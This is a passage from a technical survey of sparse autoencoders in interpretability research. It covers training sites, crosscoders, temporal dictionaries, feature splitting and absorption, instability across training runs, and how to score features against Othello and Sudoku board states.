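None of these measures shows whether a feature has a clear meaning. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, using ambiguous words such as "space", which can mean outer space or the gap between someone's teeth. They checked whether an SAE's most active feature changed when, and only when, the word's meaning changed. ReLU SAEs had the highest score for combined precision and recall, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though JumpReLU and TopK were designed to improve the trade-off between error and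 sparsity. The test considers only the most active feature, which may disadvantage some SAEs.

Few tokens in ordinary text depend on a changed state, so an SAE could recover most of the loss on average while missing the state entirely. A better test would measure loss recovered only at tokens where the old and new states lead to different predictions.

### Choosing the site

An SAE can learn from activations at several sites in each layer, most commonly the residual stream. A residual-stream SAE shows what information is present at a given depth, but not where it came from. If a feature for "D4 is black" is active after layer 5, layer 5 may have written it, or layer 2 may have written it and nothing has removed it since.

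An SAE trained on a component's output describes only what that component wrote to the residual stream. In *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, He, Ge and colleagues (2024) argue for training on component outputs because dictionaries for the embedding and for every attention and MLP output together cover everything that enters the stream. They trained such dictionaries on a six-layer Othello model. One feature in the first MLP layer's output fires when the current move is at a-4 and flips the piece above it. An SAE trained on the residual stream might have found the same feature, but the researchers would have had to work out which component wrote it.

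The component may still have copied the feature instead of computing it. Several layers may also each write part of a feature, in which case no single output dictionary will show all of it.

In an attention layer, an SAE can decompose either the final output or the heads' separate results just before the layer combines them. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used the separate results in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, joining them end to end into one vector and training a single SAE on it. Each decoder direction has one segment per head, and the segment's norm indicates how strongly that head writes the feature. A separate SAE for each head would miss features that several heads write together. The reconstructions were imperfect, recovering 88% of the loss at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small and 76% at layer 8, with an average of 15 and 20 active features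 respectively.

A dictionary can similarly be trained on either an MLP layer's output or its hidden layer, which holds the activations of individual neurons. Using the hidden layer links features directly to neurons, but He and colleagues estimate that its dictionary has about four to 16 times as many parameters as one for the output. Some hidden-layer features may also have no effect, because the MLP's output matrix maps certain combinations of neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues found compact circuits made of neurons, so it may be worth examining the neurons themselves before training a dictionary on them.

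### Why residual dictionaries cannot be subtracted

A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so subtracting the stream before the layer from the stream after it gives exactly what the layer added. One might try a similar comparison with SAE features by training one SAE on the stream before the layer and another on the stream after it, then checking which features have changed.

The small example shows why this fails. Suppose that a layer writes nothing, so the activation is (1.2, 1.6) both before and after it. The first SAE might decompose it as 2 × d₃, and the second, with a different dictionary, as 1.2 × d₁ + 1.6 × d₂. The layer would then appear to have removed one feature and created two. Matching features by number doesn't help, because feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection to feature 12 in the other. Subtracting the reconstructions instead avoids the mismatch, but it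 combines the errors of both SAEs, and those errors may be larger than the layer's write.

One remedy is to use the same dictionary at every layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treating the activations from each layer as separate training examples. Over many tokens, individual features were active at several layers, but for any one token, a feature was often active at a single layer, which varied between tokens. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. Features were active across more layers in larger models, where the stream changes less between neighbouring layers.

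A feature that switches off in a multi-layer SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model erased the information, because the model may have moved it to a different direction. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this by applying a learned transformation to each layer's activations, but it did not clearly make features stay active across more layers.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder lets a feature have a different direction at each layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, which they describe as preliminary work. The encoder adds up evidence from all the layers, and the decoder rebuilds each layer separately:

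f = ReLU(Σ_ℓ W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ) + b_enc)

x̂(ℓ) = W_dec(ℓ) · f + b_dec(ℓ)

Crosscoders can make circuits much simpler. In a hypothetical case, the network combines two features into a third and keeps all three in the residual stream for several layers. Separate SAEs would need 13 features to describe this, most of them duplicates, while an ideal crosscoder would need three. In an 18-layer model, crosscoders had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features. At large compute budgets, however, they needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss.

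The basic crosscoder is poorly suited to finding an update because each feature has only one activation per token, shared across all layers. The lengths of a feature's decoder directions show at which layers it is usually strong, but not at which layer it appeared on a particular input. The encoder also uses later layers, so the activation can depend on things the model computed after the layer in question. Lindsey and colleagues tried a "weakly causal" version in which a feature reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. They found it promising for analyzing circuits but warn that its causal account probably differs from what the model does.

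The lengths of decoder directions can also overstate how many layers a feature depends on. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers in each of four language models. They then removed each layer's activations from the encoder's input and measured how much each feature's activation changed. Features seemed to span more than seven layers when judged by the lengths of their decoder directions, but their activations depended on about two. Making the layers share parameters and randomly hiding layers during training roughly doubled the number of layers that features depended on, and reduced reconstruction error by 25–50%. However, hiding layers rewards features that the encoder can recognise from any of several layers, which may make it harder to tell when an update first appears.

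The most useful crosscoder for state updates may be one that covers a single MLP layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained one that reads the residual stream just before the MLP and reconstructs both that stream and the MLP's output, whereas a transcoder reconstructs only the output. The features fell into three clear groups: those present only before the MLP, those present only in its output, and those present in both. The output-only features are newly computed, so they are the natural place to look for an update. Many of the shared features had different directions before and after the layer. This suggests that MLP layers often pass on old information along new directions, so a new direction in an MLP's output doesn't necessarily represent new information.

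### Dictionaries that use token order

All the SAEs described so far encode each token's activation separately. They can use the context that attention has already brought into the activation, but they have no access to the features that were active at the previous token. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show that the standard loss amounts to assuming that features are independent across tokens. Language model activations don't fit this assumption, since the activations at the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one.

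Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention mechanism predicts as much as it can from earlier activations, and a sparse code describes what remains:

xₜ ≈ D · (predictable code) + D · (novel code)

This method reconstructed activations on Gemma 2 2B about as well as ordinary SAEs. In 50 synthetic stories with clear boundaries between events, Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events. Ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity within or across events and mostly grouped tokens by wording.

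The split resembles the distinction between an old state and a change to it, but "novel" here means only that the earlier activations did not predict something. A new word is novel even if it does not change the state. The novel code may still be a good place to look for updates if a researcher checks its features against the known state.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) keep the usual architecture in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* but change the training. They reserve 20% of the features for high-level information and add a loss term that rewards those features for being similar at neighbouring tokens. On a text made from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the high-level features changed smoothly at the boundaries, while those of a comparison SAE fluctuated from token to token. The added loss suits topics, which change slowly, but a game board can change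 at every move, so the loss might blur the changes a researcher wants to find. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) also points out that temporal SAEs still learn to reproduce individual tokens' activations.

Persistent SAEs learn how long each feature should last. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) give each feature j a running value h, which the decoder uses in place of the current activation a:

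hⱼ(t) = λⱼ · hⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) · aⱼ(t)

Training sets the coefficient λⱼ, which is unrelated to the sparsity coefficient λ, to a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The trace of a single activation halves with each token if λⱼ is 0.5, and takes about 69 tokens to halve if λⱼ is 0.99. Most features in the trained SAEs were fast, and a small minority were slow. The slow ones tracked broad subjects. A probe on the slowest features identified the current subject almost as well as a probe on features chosen using subject labels. The SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as BatchTopK SAEs did.

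The running value creates the same problem as a probe with memory, because the SAE itself carries information forward. If a feature fires once and *λⱼ* is 0.99, *h* stays above zero for hundreds of tokens even if the transformer discards the information immediately. Luo and colleagues think the persistence they observed came partly from this carried-over value and partly from features firing again. To find out whether the transformer keeps a state, a researcher should look at *a*, which depends only on the current token's activation. The same caution applies to the predictable code in Temporal Feature Analysis.

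Slow decay is also a poor model of some states. In Othello-GPT, a disc that nobody flips alternates between "mine" and "theirs" with every move. A running average would mix the two labels, while an ordinary SAE could represent the correct one at each move.

### Dictionaries for recurrent models

Recurrent language models make the idea of a state update more literal. A transformer keeps separate records for all the earlier tokens, but a model such as Gated DeltaNet keeps a matrix of fixed size and changes it at every token:

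Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

The first term fades and partly erases the old matrix. The second writes new content as a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector k and a row vector vᵀ. An ordinary SAE's directions don't have this form, so they can't directly replace a write. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) therefore uses a dictionary of rank-one matrices.

In a small Qwen3.5 model, Young replaced single writes to a memory matrix with the dictionary entry that was most active at that token. At 92.4% of the positions tested, this changed the model's output less than deleting the write did. The same method did no better than chance on a head in a larger model from the same family. The matrix is only where the model stores information, so a write to it doesn't necessarily change the latent state that the text describes.

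### Matching the dictionary to the question

The table matches the questions that arise in the search for an update with the activations and dictionary best suited to each.

| Question | Activations to decompose | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Is this part of the state present at a given layer and token? | Residual stream | Ordinary SAE |
| What did this attention layer write, and through which heads? | The heads' results, joined end to end | Ordinary SAE, with each direction split by head |
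| What did this MLP layer write? | MLP output | Ordinary SAE |
| Which neurons support a feature? | MLP hidden layer | Ordinary SAE, or the neurons themselves |
| Which features are new in the MLP's output? | Stream before the MLP, together with the MLP's output | Crosscoder that reads only the stream before the MLP |
| Does the same feature exist at several layers? | Residual stream at those layers | Multi-layer SAE or crosscoder |
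| Which information changes slowly over a text? | Residual stream across a sequence | Temporal Feature Analysis, temporal SAE or persistent SAE |
| What did a recurrent model write to its memory? | The memory matrix | WriteSAE |

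## Feature splitting, absorption and instability between training runs

Even a dictionary trained on the right activations can divide a state into awkward pieces. Its features depend on the size of the dictionary, which facts tend to occur together in the data, and the random initialisation. Any of these can change which feature a researcher picks to represent part of the state, and therefore which components the researcher identifies as writing it.

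### Splitting as the dictionary grows

In feature splitting, several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature from a smaller dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites an early example involving a feature for base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. In a larger SAE, this feature split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

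Larger dictionaries also capture information that smaller ones miss. To separate the two effects, Leask and colleagues inserted features from a 1,536-feature SAE into a 768-feature SAE trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, while those that closely resembled an existing feature tended to increase it, because the combined dictionary then represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the smaller SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure".

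Feature splitting can help in the search for an update. In Othello-GPT's labels, "D4 is theirs" after a move means that D4 belongs to the player who just moved, who may have flipped it on that move or owned it already. A small dictionary might have one feature for both cases, while a larger one might have a separate feature for "D4 was just flipped", which would distinguish a change of state from a state that was already present.

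But a larger dictionary might also split "D4 is theirs" into separate features by the stage of the game or the colours of neighbouring discs. A component that writes this label would then contribute a little to many features, and a researcher who studied one of those features would see only part of what the component does.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured splitting with probes that can use only a few SAE features. They count a concept as split if adding a second feature raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, "starts with L" had split into one feature for capital L and another for lower-case l. They consider such splits harmless because both features are easy to find and together they cover the concept.

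Features can also merge as the dictionary grows. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might learn nine features, one for each combination, and use only one for the blue square. The L1 penalty favours these combined features, as it did in the earlier numerical example, and a larger dictionary has more room for them.

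### How a specific feature absorbs a general one

In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it applies. This happens when one fact implies another, as "D4 was just flipped" implies "D4 is theirs". Chanin and colleagues prove that an SAE can then lower its loss by switching off the general feature whenever the specific one is active.

Let *g* and *s* be perpendicular vectors of length one, where *g* is the direction for the general fact and *s* is the direction for the specific one. Suppose each fact has strength one when it is true. The three possible inputs are then 0 (neither fact), *g* (the general fact alone) and *g* + *s* (both).

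One dictionary keeps the facts separate:

feature 1: activation = ReLU(g · x), decoder direction = g

feature 2: activation = ReLU(s · x), decoder direction = s

The other lets feature 2 absorb the general direction:

feature 1: activation = ReLU((g − s) · x), decoder direction = g

feature 2: activation = ReLU(s · x), decoder direction = g + s

When both facts are true, feature 1 in the absorbing dictionary has an activation of (g − s) · (g + s) = 1 − 1 = 0. Feature 2 has an activation of 1 and supplies *g* + *s* by itself. The table uses the frequencies from Chanin and colleagues' toy model, in which the general fact holds 25% of the time and the specific one 5%.

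| Input | Share of inputs | Activations, separate | Activations, absorbing | Reconstruction by either dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| g | 20% | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | g |
| g + s | 5% | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | g + s |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The average L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 for the separate dictionary and 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 for the absorbing one. Training therefore favours absorption, although only the separate dictionary has a feature that is active whenever D4 is theirs.

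This calculation slightly favors the absorbing dictionary, because *g* + *s* has length √2 and SAEs usually fix every direction's length at one. With that constraint, feature 2 needs an activation of about 1.41, which raises the average penalty to 0.27, still below 0.30. For an SAE that limits the number of active features, length doesn't matter, and absorption uses one fewer active feature on every input where both facts hold.

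Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial data to check this. When four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, its activation alongside the specific feature was 0.22 instead of 1, and fell to zero if its true strength dropped to 0.75. Partial absorption can also occur when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation still dropped from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

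### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using the first letters of words, since the correct answer is always known. A feature in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. It did not activate on the word "short", although the model can spell that word and a linear probe detected its first letter.

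Another feature, which fires on variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it (setting its activation to zero) had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, so that part was responsible.

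To measure how often this happened, they collected words whose first letter the probe identified but on which all the main features for that letter were inactive. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and a direction at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe correctly classified as starting with that letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

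The measure probably underestimates the problem, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several features share the general direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has copied the first letter to a later position, so ablating features at the original word has little effect. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a measure that can detect partial absorption by adding up how much of the probe's direction comes from other features when the main ones supply too little.

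Absorption isn't limited to spelling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages similar to those that activated a feature, then measured the feature's sensitivity, the share of new passages that activated it. Among 1,347 features with clear interpretations in an SAE with about a million features, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so poor imitations don't explain most of the failures. Average sensitivity fell as dictionary size grew across seven SAE variants, although absorption is only one possible cause.

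An SAE can also lose the specific facts and keep the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, but it is a different problem. Suppose that *k* related features are active, and that each direction is a shared direction plus a perpendicular part of its own with length α. If each active feature costs λ, coding all of them separately costs λk. Using only the shared direction costs λ + α²k, where the second term is the reconstruction error. The shared direction is cheaper when:

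λ > α²k / (k − 1)

For α² = 0.5, the threshold is 1.0 with two active features and 0.6 with six. If flips on different squares shared a direction, an SAE could therefore be more likely to learn a general "discs flipped" feature, one that doesn't distinguish which discs flipped, from moves that flip many. Zhang and colleagues' formula matched a direct comparison of the losses on artificial data in all 30 settings. Trained SAEs switched near the predicted point in only 12 of 16 settings, and in the other four they kept a shared feature alongside specific ones.

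### An illustration: a state feature that misses the flip

This hypothetical example applies Chanin and colleagues' absorbing solution to the start of an Othello game. Feature 1 appears to mean "D4 is theirs", and feature 2 means "D4 was just flipped".

| Move | What happens to D4 | D4 for the next player | Feature 1 without absorption | Feature 1 with absorption | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
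| Black C4 | Flips to black | Theirs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White C3 | Flips to white | Theirs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Black C2 | Stays white | Mine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White B4 | Stays white | Theirs | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With absorption, feature 1 doesn't fire on either move that flips D4. It fires only after White plays B4, when D4 has the same colour as before and the model only has to relabel it for the next player. A researcher who traced feature 1 back from the tokens where it is active would find the components that relabel an unchanged disc but miss those that update a flipped one. Ablating feature 1 after C4 would have no effect, which might suggest that the model doesn't use the state at that point.

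The activation still contains the information, because feature 2's decoder direction includes "D4 is theirs". A probe for the colour of D4 would therefore work on all four moves. If a feature disagrees with the probe only at state changes, absorption may be the cause. The feature's average accuracy can still be high if those changes are rare.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

SAE weights are initialized randomly, so training with a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Only the seeds differed, and the data and its order were the same. Paulo and Belrose matched features between the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted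 a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the features were shared between training runs. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear interpretations, so a single run may miss meaningful features that another run would find.

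In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. They called a feature stable if it had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. They also compared several types of SAE with the same dictionary size.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
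|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

These rates are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used smaller dictionaries. In both studies, the older ReLU design was the most reproducible, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' study it also gave the worst reconstruction.

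Unstable features fired on about 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features. This suggests that most unstable features can be ignored in ordinary text. The case for ignoring them is weaker when studying state updates, because a feature for a flip on one square would also fire rarely.

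### Different features in the same subspace

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the subspaces they spanned did. A subspace is a set of directions that includes all their combinations, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also approximated the unstable features in other runs well. Different runs seem to divide the same region of activation space differently.

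The same effect appeared in artificial data with 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, although it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

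Suppose a component writes (3, 4) in such a plane. One SAE has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the component appears to contribute 3 to the first and 4 to the second. Another SAE has features along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), so the component appears to contribute 5 to the first and nothing to the second. The length of the write within the plane is 5 in both cases, so an attribution to the whole plane is more likely to be consistent across seeds than an attribution to either feature.

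More training data helps only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even at the smaller sizes. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference was only 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. An SAE can therefore score well on loss recovered long before its individual features are stable. Extra data also didn't steadily reduce absorption, which is what we would expect if the training loss rewards absorption.

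Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, two runs will converge on the same features if training succeeds and the loss has only one best dictionary, ignoring feature order. The reproducible subspaces suggest that real activations may violate the second condition, since several sets of directions in a subspace can work about equally well.

### No canonical set of features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that none of its features can be broken down further. Their stitching experiment showed that small dictionaries are incomplete. To test whether features in large dictionaries are atomic, they trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE to reconstruct each direction from a smaller dictionary.

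The meta-SAE was trained on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It had 2,304 "meta-features", about four of which were active for each original feature. The direction for "Einstein" broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with E. A language model given only descriptions of the meta-features picked the correct original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

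Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and advise trying several for each task. Meta-SAEs could also help find absorption, since a feature for "D4 was just flipped" might break down into a flip and "D4 is theirs".

### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to get broad and narrow features from one dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divided a dictionary of 65,536 features into nested dictionaries. The first 2,048 features have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

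loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂(first m features)‖² + auxiliary loss for dead features

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose that the smallest dictionary contains the general feature from the earlier example but not the specific one, and that the input is *g* + *s*. The small dictionary's squared error is 1 if the general feature fires, because only *s* is missing, and 2 if it doesn't. Failing to fire now increases the error, but only if the two features fall into different groups.

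On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per first letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. It also did better on tests of removing one concept without affecting others. But it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the ordinary one, and took about 50% longer to train.

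It isn't clear that a state feature such as "D4 is theirs" would be in the smallest dictionary, which favours features that reduce the error on many inputs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that nesting the dictionaries doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) builds a hierarchy of features into the encoder. Each specific feature has an assigned parent and can be active only if the parent is, so the parent can't switch off when the child fires. Training periodically assigns new parents to features that have stopped firing. Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and found more parent-child pairs with related meanings.

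Gerasimov and colleagues addressed instability by pooling features from several training runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs first. Some features also became less reproducible during the further training, which suggests that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction. A researcher looking for a rare update should therefore check that pooling hasn't discarded it.

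### Checks to run before attribution

Training sparse autoencoders with at least three dictionary sizes shows whether the apparent state feature is an accident of one size. For each size, probes limited to one, two and three features show how many features are needed to track one value of the state. The researcher should score these probes separately on tokens where the value has just changed, where it has stayed the same, and where it is false. If a feature works well on unchanged values but often misses changes, the next step is to look for other features that are active at those changes and point partly in the state's direction.

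Training with several seeds shows which features recur. Paulo and Belrose's procedure can match features between runs, and features without a match can still be kept if the group they belong to recurs. For this search, it matters more whether each dictionary leads to the same heads, MLP layers or neurons. Differences in features between seeds may not matter if the components are the same, but if the components differ, the attribution depends on the dictionary and needs independent support.

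It is also safer to group related features before attributing them. If *u* is a probe's direction for "D4 is theirs", a group's contribution to that value at one token is:

contribution = Σᵢ fᵢ (dᵢ · u)

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its decoder direction. In the absorption example, this sum is the same for both dictionaries when *u* = *g*, even though the general feature is silent in one of them. Starting from the group's total also prevents splitting from scattering the result, although it can hide the difference between flipping a disc and relabelling it. The researcher can recover that difference by attributing the "just flipped" features separately as well.

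Features shouldn't be grouped only because they fire together. Cao and colleagues found a feature for time expressions, such as "today" and "morning", that was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The political feature looked like a special case of the time feature based on co-activation alone. Cao and colleagues avoid such errors by also requiring both decoder directions to align with a probe for the narrower concept. The same precaution makes sense in Othello, where the rules make many unrelated facts about the board occur together. Some groups, such as those that represent a character count along a curve, need more than one direction *u*.

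## Matching features to the values of the state

A researcher needs a score for how well each feature tracks the true state to compare dictionaries or decide which features belong in a group. Games, permutations and box stories allow this scoring because a program can compute the state after every token. The scores depend on which properties of the state the researcher tests, and a feature can score well even if it has little to do with updates.

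### Scoring one feature

For Othello, the researcher replays each transcript through a game engine and records the board after every move. Labels such as "mine" and "theirs" also depend on whose turn it is. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, take the turn from the replay as well, because some datasets don't mark passes and counting moves can then give the wrong player.

The next step is to describe the board with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is D4 theirs?" In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) call these board state properties and treat every SAE feature as a possible classifier for each one. A feature counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction t of its highest value in the dataset. They tried ten values of t from 0 to 0.9, and the best was usually 0.2 or less.

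Suppose a researcher compares one feature with "D4 is theirs" at 1,000 positions:

| | D4 is theirs | D4 is not theirs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Feature off | 115 | 585 | 700 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of "on" positions where the value holds. Recall is the share of positions with that value where the feature is on. F1 combines the two:

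precision = 285 / 300 = 0.95

recall = 285 / 400 ≈ 0.71

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.81

A feature can have a respectable F1 of 0.81 and still miss every position where D4 has just flipped. Suppose D4 had just flipped at 100 of the 400 positions, and the feature was off at all 100, as it could be under absorption. Its recall would then be zero at those positions and 95% at the other 300. For a study of updates, recall just after a flip matters more than recall elsewhere.

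F1 also depends on how common the value is. A feature that was always on would have an F1 of 0.57 in this example, and 0.89 if D4 were theirs 80% of the time. Several studies instead report AUROC, the probability that a feature is more active at a random position where the value holds than at a random position where it doesn't. Chance performance is an AUROC of 0.5 however common the value is, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

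### Scoring the whole dictionary

Karvonen and colleagues score a whole dictionary in two ways. Coverage is the best F1 that any single feature achieves on each property, averaged over the properties. Reconstruction measures how well the features together recover the board. They use 1,000 games to label each feature with every property it predicts with precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever any feature with that label is on, and compute the F1 of the resulting board.

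Feature splitting can lower coverage without lowering reconstruction. Suppose four features each fire at a different quarter of the positions where D4 is theirs, and nowhere else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the best F1 for this property is only 0.4. Together they identify the value perfectly, so the reconstruction is perfect. A dictionary with good reconstruction and poor coverage therefore divides the state among narrow features, which a researcher would need to attribute as a group.

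Computing coverage also means searching more than 80,000 combinations of feature and threshold for each property (8,192 features at ten thresholds), and some may fit a rare property by chance. Choosing the feature and threshold on one set of games and scoring them on another largely prevents these chance fits from inflating the score. The split has to be by game rather than by position, because neighbouring positions in the same game share most of their discs.

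### Choosing the variables

A perfect feature can get a poor score if the labels use the wrong variables. For example, a feature might be on exactly when D4 holds an opponent's disc, but be scored against the label "D4 is black". If each colour holds D4 equally often on each player's turn, D4 is white in half of the positions where the feature is on, and the feature misses half of the positions where D4 is black. Its F1 is then 0.5, and a researcher might discard it.

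This is a realistic risk, because Othello models represent discs as mine and theirs. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, March 2026), a master's thesis, confirmed this in a six-layer model trained on a 6-by-6 board. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty reached 98.0% accuracy, while probes for black, white and empty reached 75.5%.

The square is at least a suitable unit in Othello, but the cell is not one in Sudoku, according to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026). A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each row, column and 3-by-3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of Sudoku solving, in which each move places one digit in one cell. The model solved 97.5% of the test puzzles, but linear probes for the digit in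 each cell never did better than about 80%. Probes for whether a digit was present in a row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers for all 243 combinations of digit and row, column or box.

Other probes perfectly identified which digits were still possible in each empty cell. This follows from the row, column and box facts. If each of the three terms below is 1 when that part of the grid contains the digit and 0 when it doesn't, then the digit is possible when:

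row + column + box = 0

A linear probe can test whether a digit is possible in an empty cell by adding up three directions, one each for the cell's row, column and box. It can't identify the digit in a filled cell this way, because a cell's row, column and box may all contain a 5 in other cells. The directions of the probes for possible digits are consistent with such a sum. For the same digit, the average cosine similarity between two cells' probes was about 0.33 if the cells shared a row, column or box, about 0.65 if they shared two of these, and close to zero if they shared none.

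Kniazev and Fijalkow also checked that the model uses these directions. They took the digit the model was about to place and edited the activations to indicate that the cell's row, column and box already contained it. At layer 4, the logit for that placement fell by about 25 on average, and the model's top choice changed in 99% of cases.

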